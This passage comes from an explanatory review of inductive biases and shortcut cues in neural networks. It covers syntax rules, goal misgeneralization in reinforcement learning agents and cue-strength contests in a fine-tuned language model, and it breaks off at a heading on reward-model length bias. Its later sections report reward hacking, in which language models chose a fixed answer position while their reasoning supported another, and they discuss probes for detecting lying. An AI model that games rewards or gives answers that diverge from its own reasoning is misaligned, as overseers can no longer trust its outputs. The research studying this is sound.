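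Extractability measured after training is therefore no guide to reliance, and the models from which a cue was easier to extract usually relied on it less. Decoding accuracy after training was also unreliable for image classifiers. The language-model result does not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning, but it does show a limit of their measure. All the debiased models started from the same pretrained BERT, where each cue was equally extractable for all of them, so no measurement made before fine-tuning could have predicted that they would differ in reliance. Extractability before training can predict which cue a network will use only when the training method is fixed.

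### Questions formed by order or by structure

To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, English speakers move "does" to the front. A learner who sees only simple sentences could infer either a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Linguists have long debated why children learn the hierarchical rule if they rarely hear such sentences.

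In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks on questions that fit both rules. The networks also had to copy some sentences unchanged, including sentences like the one about the zebras. The researchers varied the recurrent unit and the attention mechanism, which lets the network look back at individual words of the input. The table shows the median percentage, over 100 runs, of questions whose first word followed the hierarchical rule.

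| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the basic task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

With attention by position, GRUs and LSTMs preferred opposite rules, though both use gates to control what they store and engineers often treat them as interchangeable. This may partly be because a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM can let them grow and so can count words. McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that adding such a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5 to 43 per cent, while removing it from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 per cent. Chance also mattered, since simple networks with attention by content scored from 17 to 90 per cent.

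Recurrent networks that preferred the hierarchical rule when forming questions did not prefer it in another task with the same kind of ambiguity. In this task, the networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). Every recurrent network that mastered the basic task almost always followed the linear rule. Only a network whose computations followed the correct parse tree of each sentence used the hierarchical rule in both tasks, with scores of 99 and 94 per cent. When given trees that branched to the right at every word, it scored 5 and 7 per cent.

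A ranking of the two rules can explain these results only if it depends on the network. The same was true of the results on Kharitonov and Chaabouni's artificial string tasks. Both a GRU and the tree network could learn either rule from unambiguous questions, so the results reflect a preference rather than an inability to learn the other rule.

Petty and Frank found in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers trained from scratch to turn one sentence into another also learned the linear rule. Pretraining can reverse this result. Mueller and colleagues found in *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) that pretrained models, including T5 and BART, follow the hierarchical rule after fine-tuning. Mueller and Linzen (2023) also describe this contrast between pretrained models and those trained from scratch.

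### The effect of the training objective

Transformers can acquire a hierarchical preference without pretraining. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on the question data and changed only what the networks had to predict. Under a language-modelling objective, a network predicts every word of the original sentence and of the question. Under the other four objectives, it predicts only the question, only the auxiliary, or only selected words. On conflict tests, the language-modelling transformers followed the hierarchical rule about 75 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100 per cent. Across five tasks, only language modelling gave consistently high scores. Switching to language modelling also made GRUs hierarchical on the question task.

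The transformers learned the linear rule first. Ahuja and colleagues looked for subnetworks that implement each rule by switching off attention heads, the units that gather information from other words. After about 6,000 training steps they could isolate a subnetwork that follows the linear rule, and after about 9,000 they could isolate one that follows the hierarchical rule. At 15,000 steps the full network gave the hierarchical answer 30 per cent of the time, but one subnetwork always gave it and another never did. By the end of training the network mostly followed the hierarchical rule, though the linear subnetwork remained.

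This result is evidence against the simplest speed account, in which the network keeps relying on whichever cue first lowers the loss. The network came to rely on the rule it learned more slowly, even though the one it learned faster fit all the training questions. A more careful speed account might still be right, because a language model that has learned to predict the auxiliary still has other words to predict, and the structure it learns for them may strengthen the hierarchical rule.

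### Comparing grammars without the network

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is simpler for a network that must model whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary. They tested this idea on subject–verb agreement, for which they could write complete grammars. Their context-free grammar builds sentences out of phrases, so each verb agrees with its subject. Their regular grammar adds one word at a time and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. Both grammars generate all the training sentences.

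By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a grammar G given data D is proportional to p(D | G) · p(G). Taking negative logarithms turns this into a two-part description length:

−log p(G | D) = −log p(G) − log p(D | G) + constant.

The first term is the description length of the grammar, which rises with its number of symbols and rules, and the second is the description length of the data when encoded using the grammar. The calculation doesn't involve a neural network. Two extreme grammars served as comparisons. One lists every sentence type, meaning every sequence of categories such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The other is a "one-state" grammar, in which any kind of word can follow any other. The table gives each description length in nats as grammar + data = total.

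| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Regular (linear) | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| One-state | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the shortest description, and transformers trained on those types chose the hierarchical verb form almost every time. With 12 types, the shortest description belongs to the one-state grammar, which favours neither rule, and the transformers also showed no preference, scoring about 50 per cent. Changing the settings of the prior did not change which grammar ranked first.

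This is the best case so far for a description length that ignores the learner, but it rests on two datasets, and the match is imperfect. If we compare only the grammars for the two competing rules, the hierarchical one is shorter on both datasets, yet the networks preferred the hierarchical rule on only one. The preference also varied with network depth, which a measure computed without the network can't account for. On the 12-type data, transformers with two layers followed the linear rule almost completely, while those with more than four layers showed no preference.

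The calculation also counts each sentence type once, whereas the networks trained on 50,000 sentences drawn from those types. Counting every sentence would increase the description length of the data but not that of the grammar. In the 120-type column, the regular grammar needs 252 more nats to describe than the context-free one but encodes each sentence in about 0.19 fewer nats, so it would have the shorter total description after about 1,300 sentences. A search for more compact grammars removes this reversal, because the improved context-free grammar is shorter than the improved regular one and also encodes the data in fewer nats. But at 50,000 sentences the plain list would have the shortest total description, and because it generates no new sentence types, it gives no reason to expect the hierarchical choice that the networks made. The successful prediction therefore depends on counting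 types instead of sentences, although the loss that trained the networks counted every sentence.

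## Proxy goals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labels. It acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A cue can then affect what the trained network, called an agent, seeks as well as what it recognises.

An agent that relies on the wrong cue often just becomes incompetent, whereas one with a proxy goal keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The first kind of failure occurs in the game Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 0.996. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beat this opponent but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view.

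Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into a definition. Let τ be the path an agent takes in a test environment. They compare the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some goal R with its probability if the agent is a "device" d, which only follows a fixed table of responses:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d),

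where η gives the prior weight of each goal or device. An agent has a wrong goal if it earns little reward in the test but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. They checked the definition on scripted paths through a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the target's old position, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30. For paths that mostly wandered, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation was slightly better. All squares had equal weight as possible goals, so the calculation assumed no preference for simple ones.

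Many goals can fit the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level θ "non-distinguishing" if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal R̃ is also optimal for the intended goal R:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward of policy π. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter condition, under which both goals have exactly the same optimal policies. On such levels, reward never counts against the proxy. The definitions leave open which goal an agent will learn, and a preference for simplicity is one possible answer.

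### CoinRun, the mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels at random. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train convolutional networks on the screen images for 200 million steps, usually across 100,000 levels. They then changed the levels so that the intended goal and a likely proxy no longer coincided.

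| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the right-hand end, usually missing the coin |
| Maze I | cheese in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze II | a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected every key before opening the last chest |

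The agents remained skilful in CoinRun, where they still got past enemies and obstacles, although the coin was the only source of reward. In Maze I, agents used the corner as a proxy even when the cheese was placed at random in a region around it, unless that region was quite large. In keys and chests, only opening a chest earned reward, and half the keys in the test were useless. Agents sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built simplified versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests, and their agents learned the same proxies.

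In CoinRun, the coin always lay next to a wall at the end of the level, so an agent that ran there might be moving right, seeking the wall, or returning to the coin's usual position. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 test episodes in which it reached the wall, it kept moving right through it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but an agent with that goal would have stopped at the wall.

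PPO jointly trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Training uses the critic's predictions to judge the actor's actions. In CoinRun, these predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a coin there. When the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept going. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic "be at the wall", although both used the same convolutional layers. It is therefore unclear which of these to treat as the agent's goal when comparing its simplicity with that of "get the coin".

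### Was the proxy simpler?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are "easier to learn" than the intended goal, because they either use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. But they did not compute the complexity of any goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* calls the CoinRun proxy a "simpler side-goal", also without measuring its complexity, so the claim that the proxy was simpler is an interpretation of the results.

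The interpretation is plausible for CoinRun. The coin is off the screen for most of a level, so an agent that seeks it must also move right until it appears. The intended rule therefore includes the proxy, moving right, and adds an exception for when the coin is visible. But moving right is also useful at almost every step, while the coin matters only near the end, so an account based on learning speed leads to the same prediction.

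Simplicity explains the keys-and-chests case less well. "Collect keys" and "open chests" each refer to one kind of object, so neither is obviously the shorter rule. When chests are plentiful, the number of keys limits how much reward an agent can earn, so training strongly reinforces collecting keys.

### Colour against shape in maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the Maze II test, where agents had seemed to prefer colour to shape. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, trained more than 1,000 agents, and tested each on 1,000 levels for every pair of objects.

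The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent, reaching an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

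The cause seems to be largely how the images encode colour. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so its going to the yellow gem is weak evidence of how agents weigh colour against shape in general.

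To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line.

The rest of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about both colour and shape. Agents trained on a red line, which is bright only in the red grid, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Those two objects are equally bright in that grid, so the choice of grid cannot explain the split.

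None of the simplicity measures predicts whether a particular agent will use red or green, because the two rules have the same form and length and each needs one threshold. As with the slab coordinates of equal complexity, chance differences between training runs determine which one the agent uses. A simplicity measure might still predict that agents will use a colour grid rather than shape, but that would require measuring both cues in these images.

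Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, later found the opposite preference, with shape generally mattering more than colour. They trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Resolution is one likely reason for the difference from Maze II. Brown and Young drew each object at 16 × 16 pixels, whereas in the largest mazes of the original experiment an object shrank to four pixels or fewer, too few to show much shape. Resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's objects also had recognisable shapes.

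### How strongly each feature attracts an agent

Brown and Young also modelled how a goal's features share its value. They describe an object by a list φ of zeros and ones that marks its colour and shape. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal g, its value for any object is

v(φ) = (1/τ) · (φ · Mg) / (g · Mg),

where τ is a constant and M is a matrix fitted to the agents' choices. The diagonal of M gives the strength of each feature, and the other entries show how training on one feature affects the value of another.

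The fitted strengths are 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. According to the formula, shape accounts for 67 per cent of a red cross's value to an agent trained on it, but only 44 per cent of a red diamond's. The real agents behaved consistently with this, as the one trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Whether shape or colour is the stronger cue therefore depends on the particular shape and colour, as it did for image classifiers.

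Earlier training also affects which cue an agent relies on. If an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the two-stage version of the formula gives the cross shape 25 per cent of the final value instead of 67, because red already makes the new goal attractive. Brown and Young observed this effect in their agents and compare it to gradient starvation. A fixed ranking of features by complexity would not predict it.

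The strengths come from the choices the model is meant to explain, so they are not an independent measure of simplicity. They still have some predictive power. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the choices of agents with two stages with an average error of 0.19, half the error from assuming all outcomes are equally likely. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how misleading a single run can be.

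Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly varied the availability of a goal. A mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which nearly always lay on a dish in training. The network received a stack of grids, in which one grid marked the cheese and one or more identical copies of another marked the dish. The two goals were otherwise symmetric. With a single dish grid, agents were fairly good at learning to seek the cheese, even when few training levels placed it away from the dish. Adding dish grids made agents trained in the standard way much more likely to seek the dish.

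Copying a grid strengthens its signal without shortening the rule "go to the dish" or reducing the number of thresholds the rule needs. In a linear model without hidden layers, six identical copies of an input together contribute six times as much to the output at each early training step as one copy does. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can become more likely to pursue a goal without the goal becoming simpler to state.

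### Extractability in language models trained by reward

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* measured the cues. It adapted the experiments of Lovering and colleagues to GPT-2, a small language model. Each prompt was the beginning of a film review, usually with a short prefix added. The model earned reward for continuing the review in a positive tone if the intended cue was present, and in a negative tone if it was absent. Another language model scored the tone.

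The researchers used Lovering and colleagues' ratio of code lengths, in which a higher value means the intended cue is easier to extract.

| Intended cue | Competing cue | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| even number of spaces near the start | a hyphen at the start | 0.19 |
| high rating out of ten | the word "review" | 0.57 |
| "film" instead of "movie" | the word "A" at the start | 0.65 |
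| a dollar sign, after the hash when both appear | a hash sign | 1.33 |
| a dollar sign, before the hash when both appear | a hash sign | 1.58 |
| a hyphen at the start | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 |

Every training prompt contained both cues or neither. On conflict tests, models earned more reward when the intended cue was relatively easier to extract, so they tended to adopt the more extractable cue. Results were similar for a larger GPT-2 and for four tasks about toxic text, where the ratios ranged from 0.29 to 3.42. Models also needed more disambiguating examples when the intended cue was harder to extract. They earned high reward on prompts with only the competing cue once such prompts made up 1 per cent of the training data when the intended cue was "film", 5 per cent when it was the rating and 50 per cent when it was the number of spaces.

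The evidence has some weaknesses. There were only ten tasks, and the two at the ends of the table use the same pair of cues in opposite roles. The contrast between those two tasks is extreme because the researchers designed one of the cues, the number of spaces, to be almost impossible to extract. They also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither cue. As in the original experiments, the code length partly measures learning speed.

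A more basic limitation is that the cue only indicates which of two goals applies, and training rewards the model for pursuing both. The experiment therefore shows what determines when a model writes positively, but it doesn't explain why a model might come to value one outcome over another.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests why the result might hold. Two Qwen models trained by reward mostly kept their original features and changed how much they used them, whereas training on example answers added many new features. If reward mainly selects among existing features, their extractability before reward training should affect which ones the model relies on.

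*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. Language models were trained on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and scored 31 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when it was trained on shuffled answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The experiment did not measure extractability.

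Many of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B wrote reasoning that supported the right answer but chose a wrong option in 19 or 66 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers checked the reasoning. After training on shuffled answers, the figure was at most 6 per cent. The CoinRun agents similarly kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal.

"Choose A" is a short rule, but it was also the better predictor of reward, because it worked on every training problem while a model's own calculations would sometimes be wrong. Models that were good at mathematics had less to gain from the shortcut, which could explain why the larger Qwen models resisted it. The rule's length alone cannot explain this difference between models, because it is the same for all of them.

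### From cues to goals

There is good reason to apply results about input cues to these agents, because an agent's policy is also a network trained by gradient descent and must use some feature of its input to find its target. Repeating the dish in the input made agents more likely to seek it, much as enlarging an object makes image classifiers rely on it. Features that agents already valued made it harder for them to learn new ones, as in gradient starvation. Extractability predicted which cue a language model would use when trained with rewards as well as in ordinary training.

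One objection to this evidence is that such experiments may reveal only how an agent recognises its target. An agent that approaches anything bright in the green grid need not contain a separate goal used by a planner. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The simplicity argument about learned goals, however, concerns systems that do plan. If such a system can already represent both the coin and the end of the level, the difficulty of detecting a coin in the image no longer distinguishes the two goals. The only remaining difference is the complexity of directing the planner towards one or the other, which Carlsmith estimates is small and which none of these experiments measured.

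The results about cues are therefore a reasonable guide to which object or signal an agent will rely on, if one measures the cues in the agent's actual input and accounts for its earlier training. They do not reliably predict which of two well-understood outcomes a planning system would pursue.

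## Contests between text features in a fine-tuned language model

Most of the experiments so far compared too few pairs of cues to show whether a network ranks its cues in one consistent order. A 2026 study tested nearly every pair from a list of 37 cues in text. It came out of work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was published on the forum LessWrong. The researchers call the cues "features" and estimate a "strength" for each.

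### The contests

Each cue has two values. For example, a passage is in Spanish or English, contains code or doesn't, and is truthful or asserts something false. Some cues are mechanical, such as all capitals, "leetspeak" (digits in place of some letters) or a single planted word. For each pair of cues, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote passages with all four combinations of values, and a short program added most of the mechanical cues. Both classes covered the same topics, so topic did not predict the label. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked each passage for each cue separately. The researchers could build all four combinations for 663 of the 666 possible pairs.

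In one contest, the training set contained Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. Spanish prose and English code were the conflict tests. The researchers also ran each contest with the pairings swapped, in this case training on English code and Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Fine-tuning adjusted all its weights so that it answered X or Y after a prompt containing the passage. Probing left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, averaged over the passage. A second probe used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

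To score a contest between cues A and B, the researchers took the log-odds that the classifier gave to A's label over B's label in each of the two kinds of conflict test, and averaged them:

D(A, B) = ½ · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

A general bias towards the letter X raises one of these values and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out. D is measured in nats, and a value of 2.3 means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of A's label.

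### One number per cue

The researchers then looked for strengths s that would satisfy

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

as closely as possible for all pairs. Suppose that language had a strength of 8, code 3 and lying −4. Language should then beat code by 5 nats, code should beat lying by 7, and language should beat lying by 12. Only the differences matter, since adding a constant to every strength changes no prediction.

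Chess ratings work the same way. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a player with rating θᵢ beats a player with rating θⱼ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)), so the log-odds of a win are the difference between the ratings, θᵢ − θⱼ.

As a test, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths and predicted the missing contest.

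| | Fine-tuning | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of predicted to measured margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triples in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Three quarters of the triples would be consistent in this way even if coin flips decided every contest, but the observed figures are far higher. Predicting winners is also a fairly lenient test. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that results from real games violate the model behind chess ratings, yet the ratings predict well. The fit to the margins is stronger evidence, because one number per cue accounts for most of the variation among hundreds of pairs. The relationship bends slightly at large differences, especially for the probe. A given network trained by a given method therefore has, to a good approximation, a single scale of preference.

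Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winners at or barely above chance. A predictor based only on word counts reached about 0.67. The researchers attributed this to cues such as language and code having their own vocabulary.

The scale also carries over to other models. On 100 pairs, the probe's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four larger models from three families. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92.

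The two training methods agree much less with each other. The cue strengths they produce have a rank correlation of 0.63 across the 37 cues, and the margins in individual contests have a correlation of 0.52. The rank correlation was 0.87 on an earlier list of 21 cues, and the disagreement comes mainly from the planted strings and safety-related cues added later. A cue's strength therefore depends on the training method.

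The researchers also used that earlier list of cues to test several variants of the training objective. In one, they trained a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them, on preferences in which better answers also had a particular style. The style cue that won the labelling contest also won here, which is relevant to why reward models favour long answers. In other variants, they trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. They scored how often its behaviour followed the cue that had won the labelling contest, from −1 (never) to +1 (always). The score was 0.81 after training on example answers and 0.80 after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These figures are reassuring, but they come from cue pairs with a clear winner and from a list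 without the cues on which probing and fine-tuning disagree most.

### Activation differences

For probes, a single measurement made before training largely explains the scale. The researchers calculated how far the average activations move when a cue changes from one value to the other, with the second cue balanced. Call this movement a for cue A and b for cue B. If the movements simply add, the average activations of the two training classes differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised probe points in roughly that direction. A passage on which A calls for X and B calls for Y lies at ½(a − b) from the midpoint between the classes, so the probe's score is proportional to

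(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The probe follows whichever cue moves the activations farther, and a cue's strength is the square of the distance it moves them. Hermann and colleagues derived an expression of the same form for rescaled cues. A single scale of cue strength for probes is therefore close to a mathematical consequence of how a linear probe works. The measured strengths also tracked the activation differences closely, even for odd cues such as a planted random string.

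Fine-tuning is harder to explain, because the features' strengths under it had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with activation differences averaged over the passage. Planted strings in particular were much stronger than these differences suggested. An average over a hundred tokens dilutes a string that occurs once, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to it. The rank correlation rose to 0.85 when the researchers measured the differences at the last token of the prompt, where attention has gathered information from the passage.

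Lampinen and colleagues found that a cue present in 10 per cent of their networks' training inputs took up less of the representation than an equally complex cue present in half of them. A large activation difference in a language model may therefore reflect how common a cue was in pretraining rather than how simple it is.

### When the winner changes

Reversing the correlation between two cues in the training data made little difference for most pairs, but there were clear exceptions, which a single number per cue would not predict. The model learned mood when it was fine-tuned to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the passages were confident and sad or hedged and happy. Reversing the correlation also changed which cue won between sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and hedging, and between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses.

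This happened almost only in fine-tuning, as expected from the derivation for probes. When the correlation is reversed, the classes differ by a − b and the conflict passage lies at ½(a + b), so the product is the same. The exceptions in fine-tuning usually involved cues that were correlated in the model's activations, but many correlated pairs showed no such effect, and the researchers found no rule for which pairs would. Some combinations may form a third cue. For example, "confident and happy" is close to "optimistic", and a model that learned optimism would seem to follow mood.

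When two cues had similar strengths, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which cue the model used. About 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs in these contests ended with a model that used neither cue and gave nearly every passage the same label.

The researchers could also shift the outcome with a prompt that told the model to classify by the intended cue and ignore everything else. In fine-tuning, this made the model rely more on the named cue in the large majority of cases, including most of those where that cue had been losing, although the model relied less on some of the strongest cues when they were named. The prompt hardly affected the probe, indicating that it barely changed how the model represented the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the activations there.

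Earlier work had found similar limits without any training. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two cues predicted the labels equally well. Instructions had little effect on the original version. For the version trained to follow instructions, naming the cue raised agreement with it by 42 percentage points when the cue was whether a text came from a government document or fiction, but lowered agreement by 4 points when the cue was word overlap between two sentences. Instructions generally worked least well when the model already had a strong preference for the other cue.

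Naming a cue during training can also have the opposite effect if the prompt is absent at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and often in capitals. When the prompts named the capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which only reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings. A training prompt that described this pattern recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts naming an unrelated concept did much worse.

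Tan and colleagues suggest that a trait the prompt calls for is less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. The same idea may explain the shift in the Redwood contests when the prompt names the intended cue. If the instruction makes the model use that cue from the start, gradient starvation would limit how much it learns to use the other one. The rules behind the cues stay the same, so their complexity cannot explain the shift.

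### Lying and sycophancy among the weakest cues

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest cues, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. For example, in a contest between lying and emotional tone, the fine-tuned model confidently labelled a flat-toned passage by its tone, even though every sentence it contained about the tides was false. Fine-tuning the much larger Qwen3.6-27B made all the safety-related cues stronger, but only harmful advice became much stronger. Naming the cue worked well with this larger model, even for lying.

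A cue with low strength loses when another cue fits the labels equally well, but a classifier may still be able to detect it. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found evidence that some existing truthfulness probes partly track whether a model is complying with its instructions. A probe trained on examples that separated truth from compliance scored 0.976 at ranking answers, where 1 is perfect, while most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes were perfect on new examples in which the model complied, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conflict tests.

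The data may also partly explain why lying ranked low. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may be unable to distinguish some of the false statements from true ones, which would fit the improvement at 27 billion. "Lying" in these passages means false statements in text written by another model, so the result is only indirect evidence about detecting a model's own deception.

The Redwood researchers are most concerned about how the passages were generated, which they only spot-checked. If the writing model expressed some cues less reliably than others, those cues would have been less predictive and looked weaker. The researchers consider the project slightly less rigorous than a halfway progress report in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that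 at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give about an 80 per cent chance that the overall story is right. The broad ranking deserves more trust than the position of any single cue because it recurs across several models and training methods.

### Which measure the strengths track

The researchers did not compute description length, average sensitivity or prequential code length for any of the 37 cues, so their results can only rule out some explanations. Where the probing and fine-tuning results disagree, no measure that depends only on the rule can explain both. Such a measure also cannot explain why Si and colleagues' two versions of GPT-3 behaved differently. Given sentence pairs that fitted either word overlap or entailment, the original version followed overlap 69.5 per cent of the time and the instruction-trained version 39.2 per cent.

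Program length could still predict one of the two scales. Lying fits this idea, because a program that detects false statements needs a large store of facts. The planted strings are a better test, because programs that search for "walnut", the invented word "vornetic" and the random string "xq7#Kp2v" are nearly the same length. If the model prefers features that short programs can detect, the three strings should have nearly equal strengths.

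A preference for low-sensitivity cues is consistent with the top of the ranking, because replacing one word can remove a planted string but can't turn a Spanish passage into an English one. Signal strength predicts the same order, since cues that run through the whole passage also change the activations at every position. Planted strings were unexpectedly strong in fine-tuning, which is some evidence against the sensitivity explanation.

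Signal strength is the best-supported explanation for which cue a probe relies on, but making a cue more intense in the text is a poor way to increase its signal strength. When the researchers exaggerated the losing cue, for example by making every sentence a lie, the probe's result shifted by 0.22 nats on average and the winner changed in one of 663 contests. With fine-tuning, the shift was 3.7 nats, which changed the winner in 58 per cent of near-ties but in no decisive contest.

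Learning speed might connect the two methods. For a linear probe, the tangent kernel is the product h(x) · h(x′) of two passages' activations, so a cue that moves the activations farther has a larger eigenvalue and the probe learns it faster. In fine-tuning, the kernel also includes the gradients of all the earlier layers, which activation differences leave out. The output layer's part of the kernel depends on the activations at the last token, which may be why differences measured at that token predict fine-tuning better. Applying the alignment measure from *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* to Qwen3-1.7B before fine-tuning would show whether learning speed predicts the 37 strengths.

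## Length and style cues in reward models

Developers train chatbots with reward models like the one in the Redwood contests. Answer length is the style cue that causes the most trouble.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person, or sometimes another model, preferred one answer, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. Training minimises the pairwise loss

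−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ turns the difference in reward into the model's probability for the recorded choice. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to write answers with high rewards, or sample several answers from it and keep the one with the highest reward.

Because the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, any difference between the answers can serve as a cue. The intended cue is quality, but length also fits a majority of the labels, because fuller answers are often better and people choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often.

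### How much of the reward comes from length

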